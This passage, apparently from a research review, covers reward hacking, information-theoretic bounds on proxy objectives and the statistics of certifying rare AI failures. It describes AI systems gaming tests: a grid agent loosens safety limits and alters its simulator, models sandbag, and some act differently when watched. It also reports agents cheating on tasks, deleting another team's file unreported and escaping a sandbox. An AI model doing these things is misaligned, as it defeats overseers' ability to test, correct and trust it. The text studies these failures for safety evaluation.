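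The usual KL penalty compares the choices that two policies make in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared how often each policy reaches each situation, because small changes in individual choices can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range.

| True reward, median of five runs | Traffic, in thousands | Insulin, in thousands | Language model |
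|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL penalty on situations and choices | −1.25 | −48.9 | not separate |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

In the insulin simulation, almost all of the improvement came from comparing situations, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. For the language model, where the two comparisons are equivalent, chi-squared did slightly better than KL and varied less between runs. The experimental case for chi-squared is therefore weaker than the theoretical one. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method. Liu and colleagues point out that developers couldn't do this, because they don't know the true reward during training.

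Liu and colleagues identified another practical problem with the bound, which applies only if the optimised policy stays within situations that the base policy sometimes reaches. A program has to estimate the ratios, usually with a neural network. They found that some policies trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited situations that the base policy never reached, because the network had too little training to detect them. More training reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues' own method trains a policy to perform as well as possible under the worst true reward compatible with the known correlation. It did better by that standard, but it relies on the same kind of estimate. In two simulations, their network detected no unfamiliar situations, but they acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

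A strict penalty also prevents useful improvements. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore varies the strictness from prompt to prompt, between a looser rule based on KL and a stricter one based on chi-squared. The choice depends on an estimate of how the scores are distributed near the maximum. Rewards in the paper have an upper limit, so "heavy tail" here means that many responses score close to that limit, which is different from the property in Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

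### Do more capable systems find more rare failures?

If a flawed option scores higher than every other option and a system can reach it, a better search is more likely to find it. A planner that tried 1,000 random layouts would block the fire exits in about one run in a thousand, while one that could examine every layout would always block them. Greater capability can also make each failure more harmful, so even an unchanged failure rate becomes less acceptable.

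Yao (2025) goes much further in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that as systems become more capable, the acceptable error rate approaches zero, while training for capability generally pushes a system away from safety. The claim about training is too strong as a general rule. When a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent, optimising it more strongly raises the true reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, policies with a suitable penalty did better than the base policy in every environment, while policies with no penalty did worse.

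Developers can also limit the search if they know where it starts to fail. Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts to choose a maximum n for each combination of task and reward model, then tested those limits on the other half. For the six combinations with bad upper tails, this raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. More capable reward models might have fewer flaws for the search to find.

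These replies are convincing for failures that developers can observe, but much less so for very rare ones. If a flaw affects one response in a million, it will probably not appear in a test with 32 responses to each of a few hundred prompts. A later system that searches a million candidates would have a 63% chance of finding it. Good results at today's level of optimisation are therefore weak evidence about a much stronger optimiser, even if the reward model stays the same.

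A more capable system might understand what people want well enough to notice the flaw. For example, a planner might predict that the highest-scoring layout would trap people in a fire. But that prediction would change its choice only if its objective penalised trapping people.

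## How much information about preferences safety requires

An objective that penalises trapping people in a fire must contain some information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derived a minimum amount of this information, measured as mutual information.

### What the designer passes on

In their model, an outcome is everything that follows once an agent starts work. The true reward function gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. Those preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy reward function. G is now the whole true reward function, S is the whole proxy, and I(G;S) is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. If the designer conveys this information in a fixed-length message, it must be at least I(G;S)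 bits long, whether it consists of code, written principles or people's ratings of answers.

The agent learns how its environment works and then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls this objective "consequentialist" because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. The theorem doesn't cover an objective that rewards an agent for copying what people do.

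Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there may be far too many others to list in advance.

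### An ignorant policy and an ignorant objective

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a policy is uninformed, meaning it has no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best average true reward such a policy can achieve is roughly what the designer has before deploying any AI.

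An uninformed reward function contains just as little information about human preferences, but the agent that optimises it knows the environment thoroughly. Suppose an untrained network turns camera images into scores, and a superintelligent robot maximises them. The robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score highest. People would probably much prefer the robot on the floor to this outcome.

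Performance counts as catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold v between these two levels. The later definition replaced the two levels with baseline and orthogonal value.

### The bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring about exactly that outcome. The designer doesn't know the environment, so the theorem averages attainability over all the environments that might be the real one. Let a be the largest such average for any outcome. Let the reference level b be the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that reward.

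Suppose that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable. Then an agent can achieve an average true reward of v or more only if

I(G;S) ≥ (1/a) × d(v‖b),

where d(v‖b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1−v) log₂[(1−v)/(1−b)]. This is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and b.

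For a threshold of 0.5 and a reference level of 0.001,

d(0.5‖0.001) = ½ log₂ 500 + ½ log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.483 − 0.499 = 3.984 bits.

If every outcome has an attainability of at most one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits of information about the true reward. Lowering the reference level to one in a million raises this requirement only to about 9 million bits, because it depends on the logarithm of the reference level. Lowering the attainability limit to one in a billion instead raises the requirement to 4 billion bits.

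*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a bound of a similar shape for a different problem, the number of bits that N agents must exchange to reach nearly the same estimates on M tasks. That number grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε), where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. In both results, each question requires a modest number of bits, but the total is huge because there are so many questions to settle.

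### Why the bound holds

A special case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose a company will send a robot to one of four equally likely warehouses, but has to write the robot's objective before it knows which. Each warehouse has its own long list of layouts. Each layout has a one-in-eight chance of being safe, independently of the others. Safe layouts are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A layout is attainable only if the robot goes to that layout's warehouse, so a is 1/4.

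In each warehouse, the robot will choose the layout with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy amounts to a list of four layouts, one per warehouse. A layout chosen without any information is safe with probability 1/8. By the data-processing inequality, raising that probability to q takes at least d(q‖1/8) bits. If the layout must always be safe, the minimum is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The layouts in different warehouses are unrelated, so information about one doesn't help with the others, and the requirements add up to 12 bits. If the robot only has to be safe half the time on average, the minimum is lowest when it is equally safe in every warehouse, because d is convex. Favourite layouts that are safe half the time in each warehouse require at least 4 × 0.596 ≈ 2.4 bits, while perfecting two warehouses and neglecting the other two takes 6. With a million warehouses and one safe layout in a thousand,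 the same calculation gives the 4 million bits above.

The general proof replaces the fixed warehouses with a cap of a on the average probability of any outcome, so the agent's results must be spread over at least 1/a outcomes. The proxy has to fill roughly its top 1/a places with good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which needs many alternatives because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

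### Necessary and never sufficient

Under its assumptions, the theorem gives a lower bound on how many bits a safe proxy needs, but a proxy with more than that may still be disastrous. The simplest example is an agent that maximises the true reward multiplied by −1. Its objective contains all the information about the designer's preferences, but the agent does as badly as possible.

The theorem also does not support using the tracking score as a safety score, because a safe proxy can have a very low tracking score. For example, there might be a trillion layouts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, all independently. Specifying which layouts are safe would then take about 11.4 billion bits.

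| Proxy reward | I(G;S), in bits | Tracking score | How often the agent picks an unsafe layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each of 14 million safe layouts, 0 for all others | about 160 million | 1.4% | less than once in a million |
| Correct for all layouts except 14 million unsafe ones, which get 2 | about 11.4 billion | 100% | all but once in a million |

The short list works because at least one of its 14 million layouts is almost certain to be attainable. The nearly correct proxy is right about 99.9986% of layouts, but it fails because at least one of the layouts it gets wrong is also almost certain to be attainable. It still scores 100% because anyone who knows the code can read a 2 as "unsafe". A proxy with a single exception, like the one that blocked the fire exits, would do harm in this example only if that one layout were attainable.

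Without that protection, a single exception is enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study an optimiser that can eventually put all its probability on the states it values most. They call a proxy catastrophic if strong optimisation drives the true value to its minimum.

They proved that if people regard no state as perfect, any tolerance for error that allows even one wrong state also allows a catastrophic proxy. The result is milder if some states are perfect, because a bad state can then only tie with them unless the proxy also marks them down. If 100,000 states out of a million are perfect, and people distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 100,001 states. In a continuous world, however, adding a narrow enough spike at the worst state always produces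 a catastrophic proxy.

Knowing everything people care about isn't enough either. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but trades them off at a different rate. It may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the test is strict.

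Even the safety in Marklund and colleagues' theorem is an average. For a million warehouses with one safe layout in a thousand, the minimum information depends on the required success rate as follows.

| How often the chosen layout must be safe | Minimum I(G;S), in bits |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 3,983,614 |
| 99% of the time | 9,785,348 |
| All but once in a million | 9,965,753 |
| Always | 9,965,784 |

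Only 31 bits out of nearly 10 million separate a proxy that fails once in a million from one that never fails.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody's preferences give independent rewards to different outcomes. If they did, learning that one outcome is good would reveal nothing about any other. Two futures for the electricity grid that differed only in the timing of one log entry would have unrelated values, and the designer would have to specify each value separately.

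Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem that allows limited generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and that different groups have independent rewards. The bound has the same form, but a is now the attainability of the most attainable group, meaning the chance that a capable agent can bring about some outcome in that group.

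They argue that this need not help much. In an environment with no randomness, where the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome. But suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable independently with a probability of one in a million. The agent can then reach the group 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. Similar outcomes often face the same obstacle, but a capable agent that finds one route blocked can often reach nearly the same result by another. Without an estimate of how often agents can do this, the theorem can't show whether safety requires much information about preferences.

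For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is doubtful as an input to the bound, because the factor d(v‖b) grows with the bits required to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits required to describe it completely. At a threshold of 0.5, the factor would reach a terabyte only if the reference level were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all conceivable data logs, since most would be random noise. But designers already know that noise is worthless, and any model trained on human writing could reflect this from the start. Mutual information doesn't count knowledge already built into the starting probabilities, and the assumption of independent, identically distributed rewards excludes such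 knowledge.

The theorem also assumes that what is attainable is unrelated to what people want. In their later paper on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues give reasons to expect a connection. People have long been improving the world, and evolution has fitted their needs, such as the need for oxygen, to their surroundings. A real warehouse, for example, usually has fire exits before a robot arrives. Good outcomes may therefore be easier to reach than the theorem implies, and the surroundings may contain information about preferences that nobody has to put into the proxy.

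The optimiser in the theorem is also an extreme case, because it maximises the proxy exactly in a known environment and never receives a correction. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer changes. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a model isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective once deployed, though it might behave as if it were. They leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

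The theorem seems to have no published reply yet. The closest criticism is Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, which examines an earlier theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about proxies that leave out some of what people value. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. Optimizing a proxy that measures only happiness raises happiness to 4.25 and lowers beauty to 0. The total of 4.25 is a loss for people who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for people who started with 2 of each. The earlier theorem guarantees harm only if the neglected value can fall far enough.

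The same question applies to Marklund and colleagues' threshold. Their case for catastrophe assumes that the world before deployment is much better than the result of optimising an arbitrary goal. This is plausible for a functioning electricity grid, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Restrained optimisation

An agent with very little information about preferences can be useful if it doesn't optimise too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They start from the policies that look best to someone with no information, give each the same probability, multiply each probability by exp(expected proxy reward/λ), and rescale. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. They proved that for any limit on I(G;S) above zero, there is a proxy within the limit and a value of λ for which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the starting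 policies are sometimes better than others.

The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Making η small makes the information as small as desired. When optimisation is very weak, the true reward rises by approximately (η/λ) times its average variance among the starting policies, which is positive.

For example, suppose two policies lead to two separate outcomes, each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. If η is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy carries at most 0.0036 bits about the two rewards. The average variance is 0.125, so with λ = 10, the average true reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.501. The theorem doesn't guarantee more than this small improvement, and it gives the designer no way to find the right λ without knowing the true reward.

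Developers restrain language models in a similar way when they penalise KL divergence from a base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn that this can fail for advanced agents. They show that a KL constraint no longer reliably controls the agent's behaviour if the base model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. The choice of base model therefore matters as well as the size of the penalty.

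Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. If it picks from the top 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it would be under random choice. Picking the best of 100 random actions has the same limit. But the agent gives up most of the benefit of finding the best action.

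### Learning preferences along the way

Restraint limits the good an agent can do, so Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting it keep learning what the designer wants. The agent could get feedback from the designer, who watches it act, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and infer preferences from its surroundings. They prove no theorem about this, but their simple case shows why it might help. Most of the 4 million bits are needed because the plan covers a million warehouses, and the robot will visit only one of them.

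A robot that could ask questions after arriving would need to find just one safe layout. If one layout in a thousand is safe, it would need about 1,000 questions on average. The answers would carry only about 11 bits in total, because nearly all of them would be the expected "no".

Recent work has made learning from people's choices much more efficient. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team that includes Van Roy, describes a method that continually updates a language model and its reward model as choices between pairs of responses come in. The method uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000 choices collected in advance. The team projects that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with the conventional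 one.

A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so 20,000 choices provide at most 20,000 bits, far below the 4 million in the worked example. But the language model had already learned much from its earlier training. Another AI model simulated the human choices, and Asghari and colleagues measured success by the average rate at which that model preferred the new responses on 1,000 prompts. The experiment therefore didn't test for catastrophic failure.

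The choice of questions the agent asks also matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proved that some existing methods waste comparisons on differences that matter little for improving the policy. These methods' losses relative to the best policy can grow in proportion to time for an exponentially long period. Li and Yan's alternative concentrates on the uncertainties that matter most for choosing a better policy, and has a much lower limit on total losses. As with Christiano's target for low-stakes alignment, this limit can still allow a rare disaster.

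Asking the designer questions also makes safety depend on the designer's rare errors. Suppose the designer recognises every safe layout but mistakenly approves one unsafe layout in a thousand. Because only about one layout in a thousand is safe, about half of the layouts the designer approves will be unsafe, even though 99.9% of the designer's answers are correct. A more capable agent might also present an unsafe layout in a way that makes the designer more likely to approve it, if the agent's current proxy rewards the result.

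## What can be estimated from samples

An evaluator has to estimate a real AI system's tracking score or failure rate from a limited number of test cases. A test log records what people asked for and what the system did, but not what they wanted, so someone has to fill in the goal for each case. If that person is wrong once in a thousand cases, a perfect robot will appear to fail once in a thousand orders. If they misread requests the same way the robot does, its failures won't appear at all. The goal the system actually pursues is even harder to observe because, as Young points out, people have direct access only to behaviour under observation.

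### Certifying a high score

Even with perfect labels, a high score is hard to certify. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied methods that turn N pairs of observations into a lower bound on mutual information. They required the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. For N of 50 or more, they proved that any such method will, at least 96% of the time, report no more than

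2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits.

Information about a goal can't exceed the goal's entropy, so anyone who certifies 20 bits of information also certifies at least 20 bits of entropy. Suppose an evaluator logs 100 orders from a warehouse, all for different items. The warehouse might stock a million items, but if it stocked only 50,000 equally popular ones, 100 orders would still all be different about 90% of the time, and the entropy would be only 15.6 bits. A method that reported 20 bits from any such log would usually be wrong if the warehouse were the smaller one.

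For a 20-bit goal, the formula sets a minimum of only about 84 samples, though more may be needed. The minimum is prohibitive for larger amounts of information. Certifying 120 bits would take at least 100 quadrillion samples. For the 4 million bits that a safe proxy needed in the example with a million warehouses, the minimum number of samples would be about 600,000 digits long.

McAllester and Stratos also proved a stricter limit of log₂ N bits for the KL divergence between distributions P and Q, when the evaluator knows P exactly but has only N samples from Q. Certifying 20 bits therefore requires at least 2²⁰ samples, or about a million. The proof replaces Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under the mixture as under P, so the divergence between P and the mixture is at most log₂ N. But N draws from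 the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from P, in which case they are indistinguishable from draws from Q. A method that reliably avoids certifying too much for the mixture therefore cannot reliably certify more than log₂ N bits for Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) applies a version of this theorem to mutual information and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information.

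McAllester and Stratos suggest an estimator that gives up the guarantee. It trains one model to predict a variable on its own and another to predict it from the second variable, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. In an artificial test with 153 bits of mutual information and batches of 128 pairs, this method gave an estimate of 150 bits. An established method, whose estimates can't exceed log₂ of the batch size, gave 7 bits.

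On pairs of English and German sentences with the same meaning, the new method estimated 55 bits of mutual information. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the sentences no longer matched, the estimate was −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so that estimate was off by at least 2.6 bits. This error is small compared with 55 bits, but it is about 130 times the 0.02-bit difference between a 99.9% score and a perfect one on a 20-bit goal.

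### Certifying a low failure rate

These limits apply to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. A warehouse owner who knows that customers order all 2²⁰ items equally often knows that H(G) is 20 bits. The owner then needs only an upper bound on the deficit, which Fano's inequality provides given an upper bound on the failure rate.

If a system has failure rate ε, the probability that it passes all n independent trials is about e^(−nε), which falls to 5% when nε is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

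| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Lowest tracking score consistent with that limit, for a 20-bit goal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 98.6% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.84% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99979% |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.9999997% |

Certifying a score of 99.9% takes about 4,800 orders without a failure. At 10,000 orders a day, 3 billion orders take more than 800 years. If one order in n fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes 4.7 million orders instead of 3 million. An owner who retrains the robot partway through has to start again, because the earlier orders tested a different system.

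The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for the mix of situations in the test. If stop commands are one in a million, 3 million random instructions will include about three. A robot that obeyed all three might still ignore up to 63% of stop commands, at the same 95% confidence. To show that the failure rate for each item is at most one in a thousand, the owner would need 3,000 orders per item without a failure, or about 3.1 billion in all. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for general-purpose AI systems, because the range of possible inputs and outputs is effectively unlimited.

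### Making rare failures common in tests

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed by making failures more common in the test, then giving each one less weight to correct for this. Suppose system A fails exactly when the lighting is unusual, which happens once in a million orders. In a simulation, the evaluator raises the frequency of that lighting to one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often. A test of 10,000 orders then produces about 100 failures, each of which counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary testing would need about 100 million orders to produce as many failures.

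The method works badly if the evaluator doesn't know all the causes of failure. If half of A's failures came from smudged labels instead of lighting, the same test would usually include no smudged labels, and the estimate would be half the true rate. Occasionally the test would include one, which would count as about one whole failure and raise the estimate to about a hundred times the true rate.

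Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction for the next token. They tested three small language models on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To measure the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 model calls, too few to expect ordinary sampling to produce the target token even once.

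Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target token, then corrected their estimates for the search. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity without needing to find such an input. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each record of that activity into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part to turn n records into n² artificial ones. The other fitted a bell curve. The search methods were the most accurate overall, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

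Search can't feasibly find some inputs, even when the probability of the output they produce is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code can be estimated by treating the codes as random. If an AI system misbehaved only after a secret password, finding that password by search would be similarly difficult.

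In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same benchmark and found that the search methods often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real system wouldn't know. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

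Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in a million, for example, is about as likely as passing 20 stages that each have a probability of one half. Their method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and worse when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as an evaluator worried about catastrophes would usually want.

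### Rare harmful answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question safely many times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

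One way to sample fewer answers is to alter a model's internal activity so that it is less likely to refuse, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give a harmful answer. This has taken 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The estimates were very sensitive to wording. The model Phi-4 was estimated to have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 19% for a rewording that wasn't designed to get around the model's safeguards. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about another. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful.

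Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where they could check the results most reliably, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even counting the compute used to train the copy.

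The errors were still large. When each estimate used 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events that rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. An event with a probability of one in 100 million could therefore be estimated at one in 1.6 billion.

A retrained copy might also learn only some of the ways the original model can fail. The variance of the estimate depends on a chi-squared divergence between the original model's failures and the copy's. The largest contributions to that divergence come from failures the copy rarely produces, so the samples can look consistent even when the estimate is badly wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples can't show that the copy covers failures they haven't observed.

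### Forecasting from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how bad the worst queries would be in a much larger deployment. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolated from how this probability rose among the worst test queries.

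Let Q(n) be the threshold for which only one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. Their method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The next table gives an invented example.

| Queries per exceedance, n | Elicitation probability, Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
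| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The exponent falls from 6 to 4 between the two measured rows, so the forecast cuts it by a third at each further step. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, justifies assuming such a trend. The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

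They tested it on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries was too low 72% of the time.

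Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less work than sampling many answers and checking them. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests, but real deployments can be millions of times as large.

The forecasts also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Extrapolation also cannot predict a failure unrelated to the tested cases. System B fails only on stop commands, so an evaluator who tested it on a million ordinary orders would still have no trend to extrapolate.

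### Systems that behave differently in tests

The deceptive gardener, whose behaviour depends on the observation variable O, could go 3 million watched weeks without a mistake. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate in watched weeks, but the gardener would still plant the wrong thing half the time in unwatched weeks.

A system can mislead an evaluator even if it doesn't recognise every test. Suppose it misbehaves in one in every thousand real uses, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. The failure rate in tests is then one in 100,000. An evaluator who runs 30,000 tests has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, they would set an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate, a tenth of the rate in real use.

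Current models sometimes try to work out what a test is measuring. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what the test measured. This made its strategy ineffective, but a model that understood its evaluators better might succeed.

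Asking models about their behaviour afterwards is also unreliable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Wu and Hilton suggest that an evaluator could define a distribution of inputs wide enough to include anything the system might meet in use, even if each input was very improbable, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe under that distribution. The system would then face no real situations outside the distribution in which it could behave differently. But this depends on methods that can estimate extremely small probabilities without finding an example of the event, and Wu and Hilton's best methods needed to find one.

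### Failure rates in current models

Published tests of leading models mostly measure failures that are common enough to count. AISI gave several models cybersecurity tasks and counted it as cheating when a model took a shortcut that was against the rules or outside the task's scope. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model did 475 runs, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between the two OpenAI models could be due to chance.

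Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

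If a warehouse robot made random mistakes at those two rates, its tracking scores on a 20-bit goal would be about 98.9% and 32%. The benchmark can therefore show large differences between models, but it can't show whether any of them fails catastrophically once in a million runs. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, for a total of at least 125 runs per model. Even 125 independent runs without any cheating would only put an upper limit of 2.4% on the cheating rate.

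The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same 0.8% rate as a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. If the one bad scenario involved something much more important than storage space, the first model would be far more dangerous.

Measured rates also depend on how evaluators look for failures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audits 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models. Without a warning against cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of one cybersecurity benchmark's logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts in another study, but the audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing. The strictest warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though warnings made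 four models cheat more.

Common failures might be evidence about rare ones. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse problems when more is at stake. This is plausible if the same tendency causes both. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. But nobody has shown how to convert a cheating rate on ordinary tasks into a probability of catastrophe. A model that rarely cheats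 could still have a dangerous flaw that the tests never trigger.

A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably have produced it too. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and a safe system would pass the evaluation 95% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 0.6%. If a dangerous system would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%.
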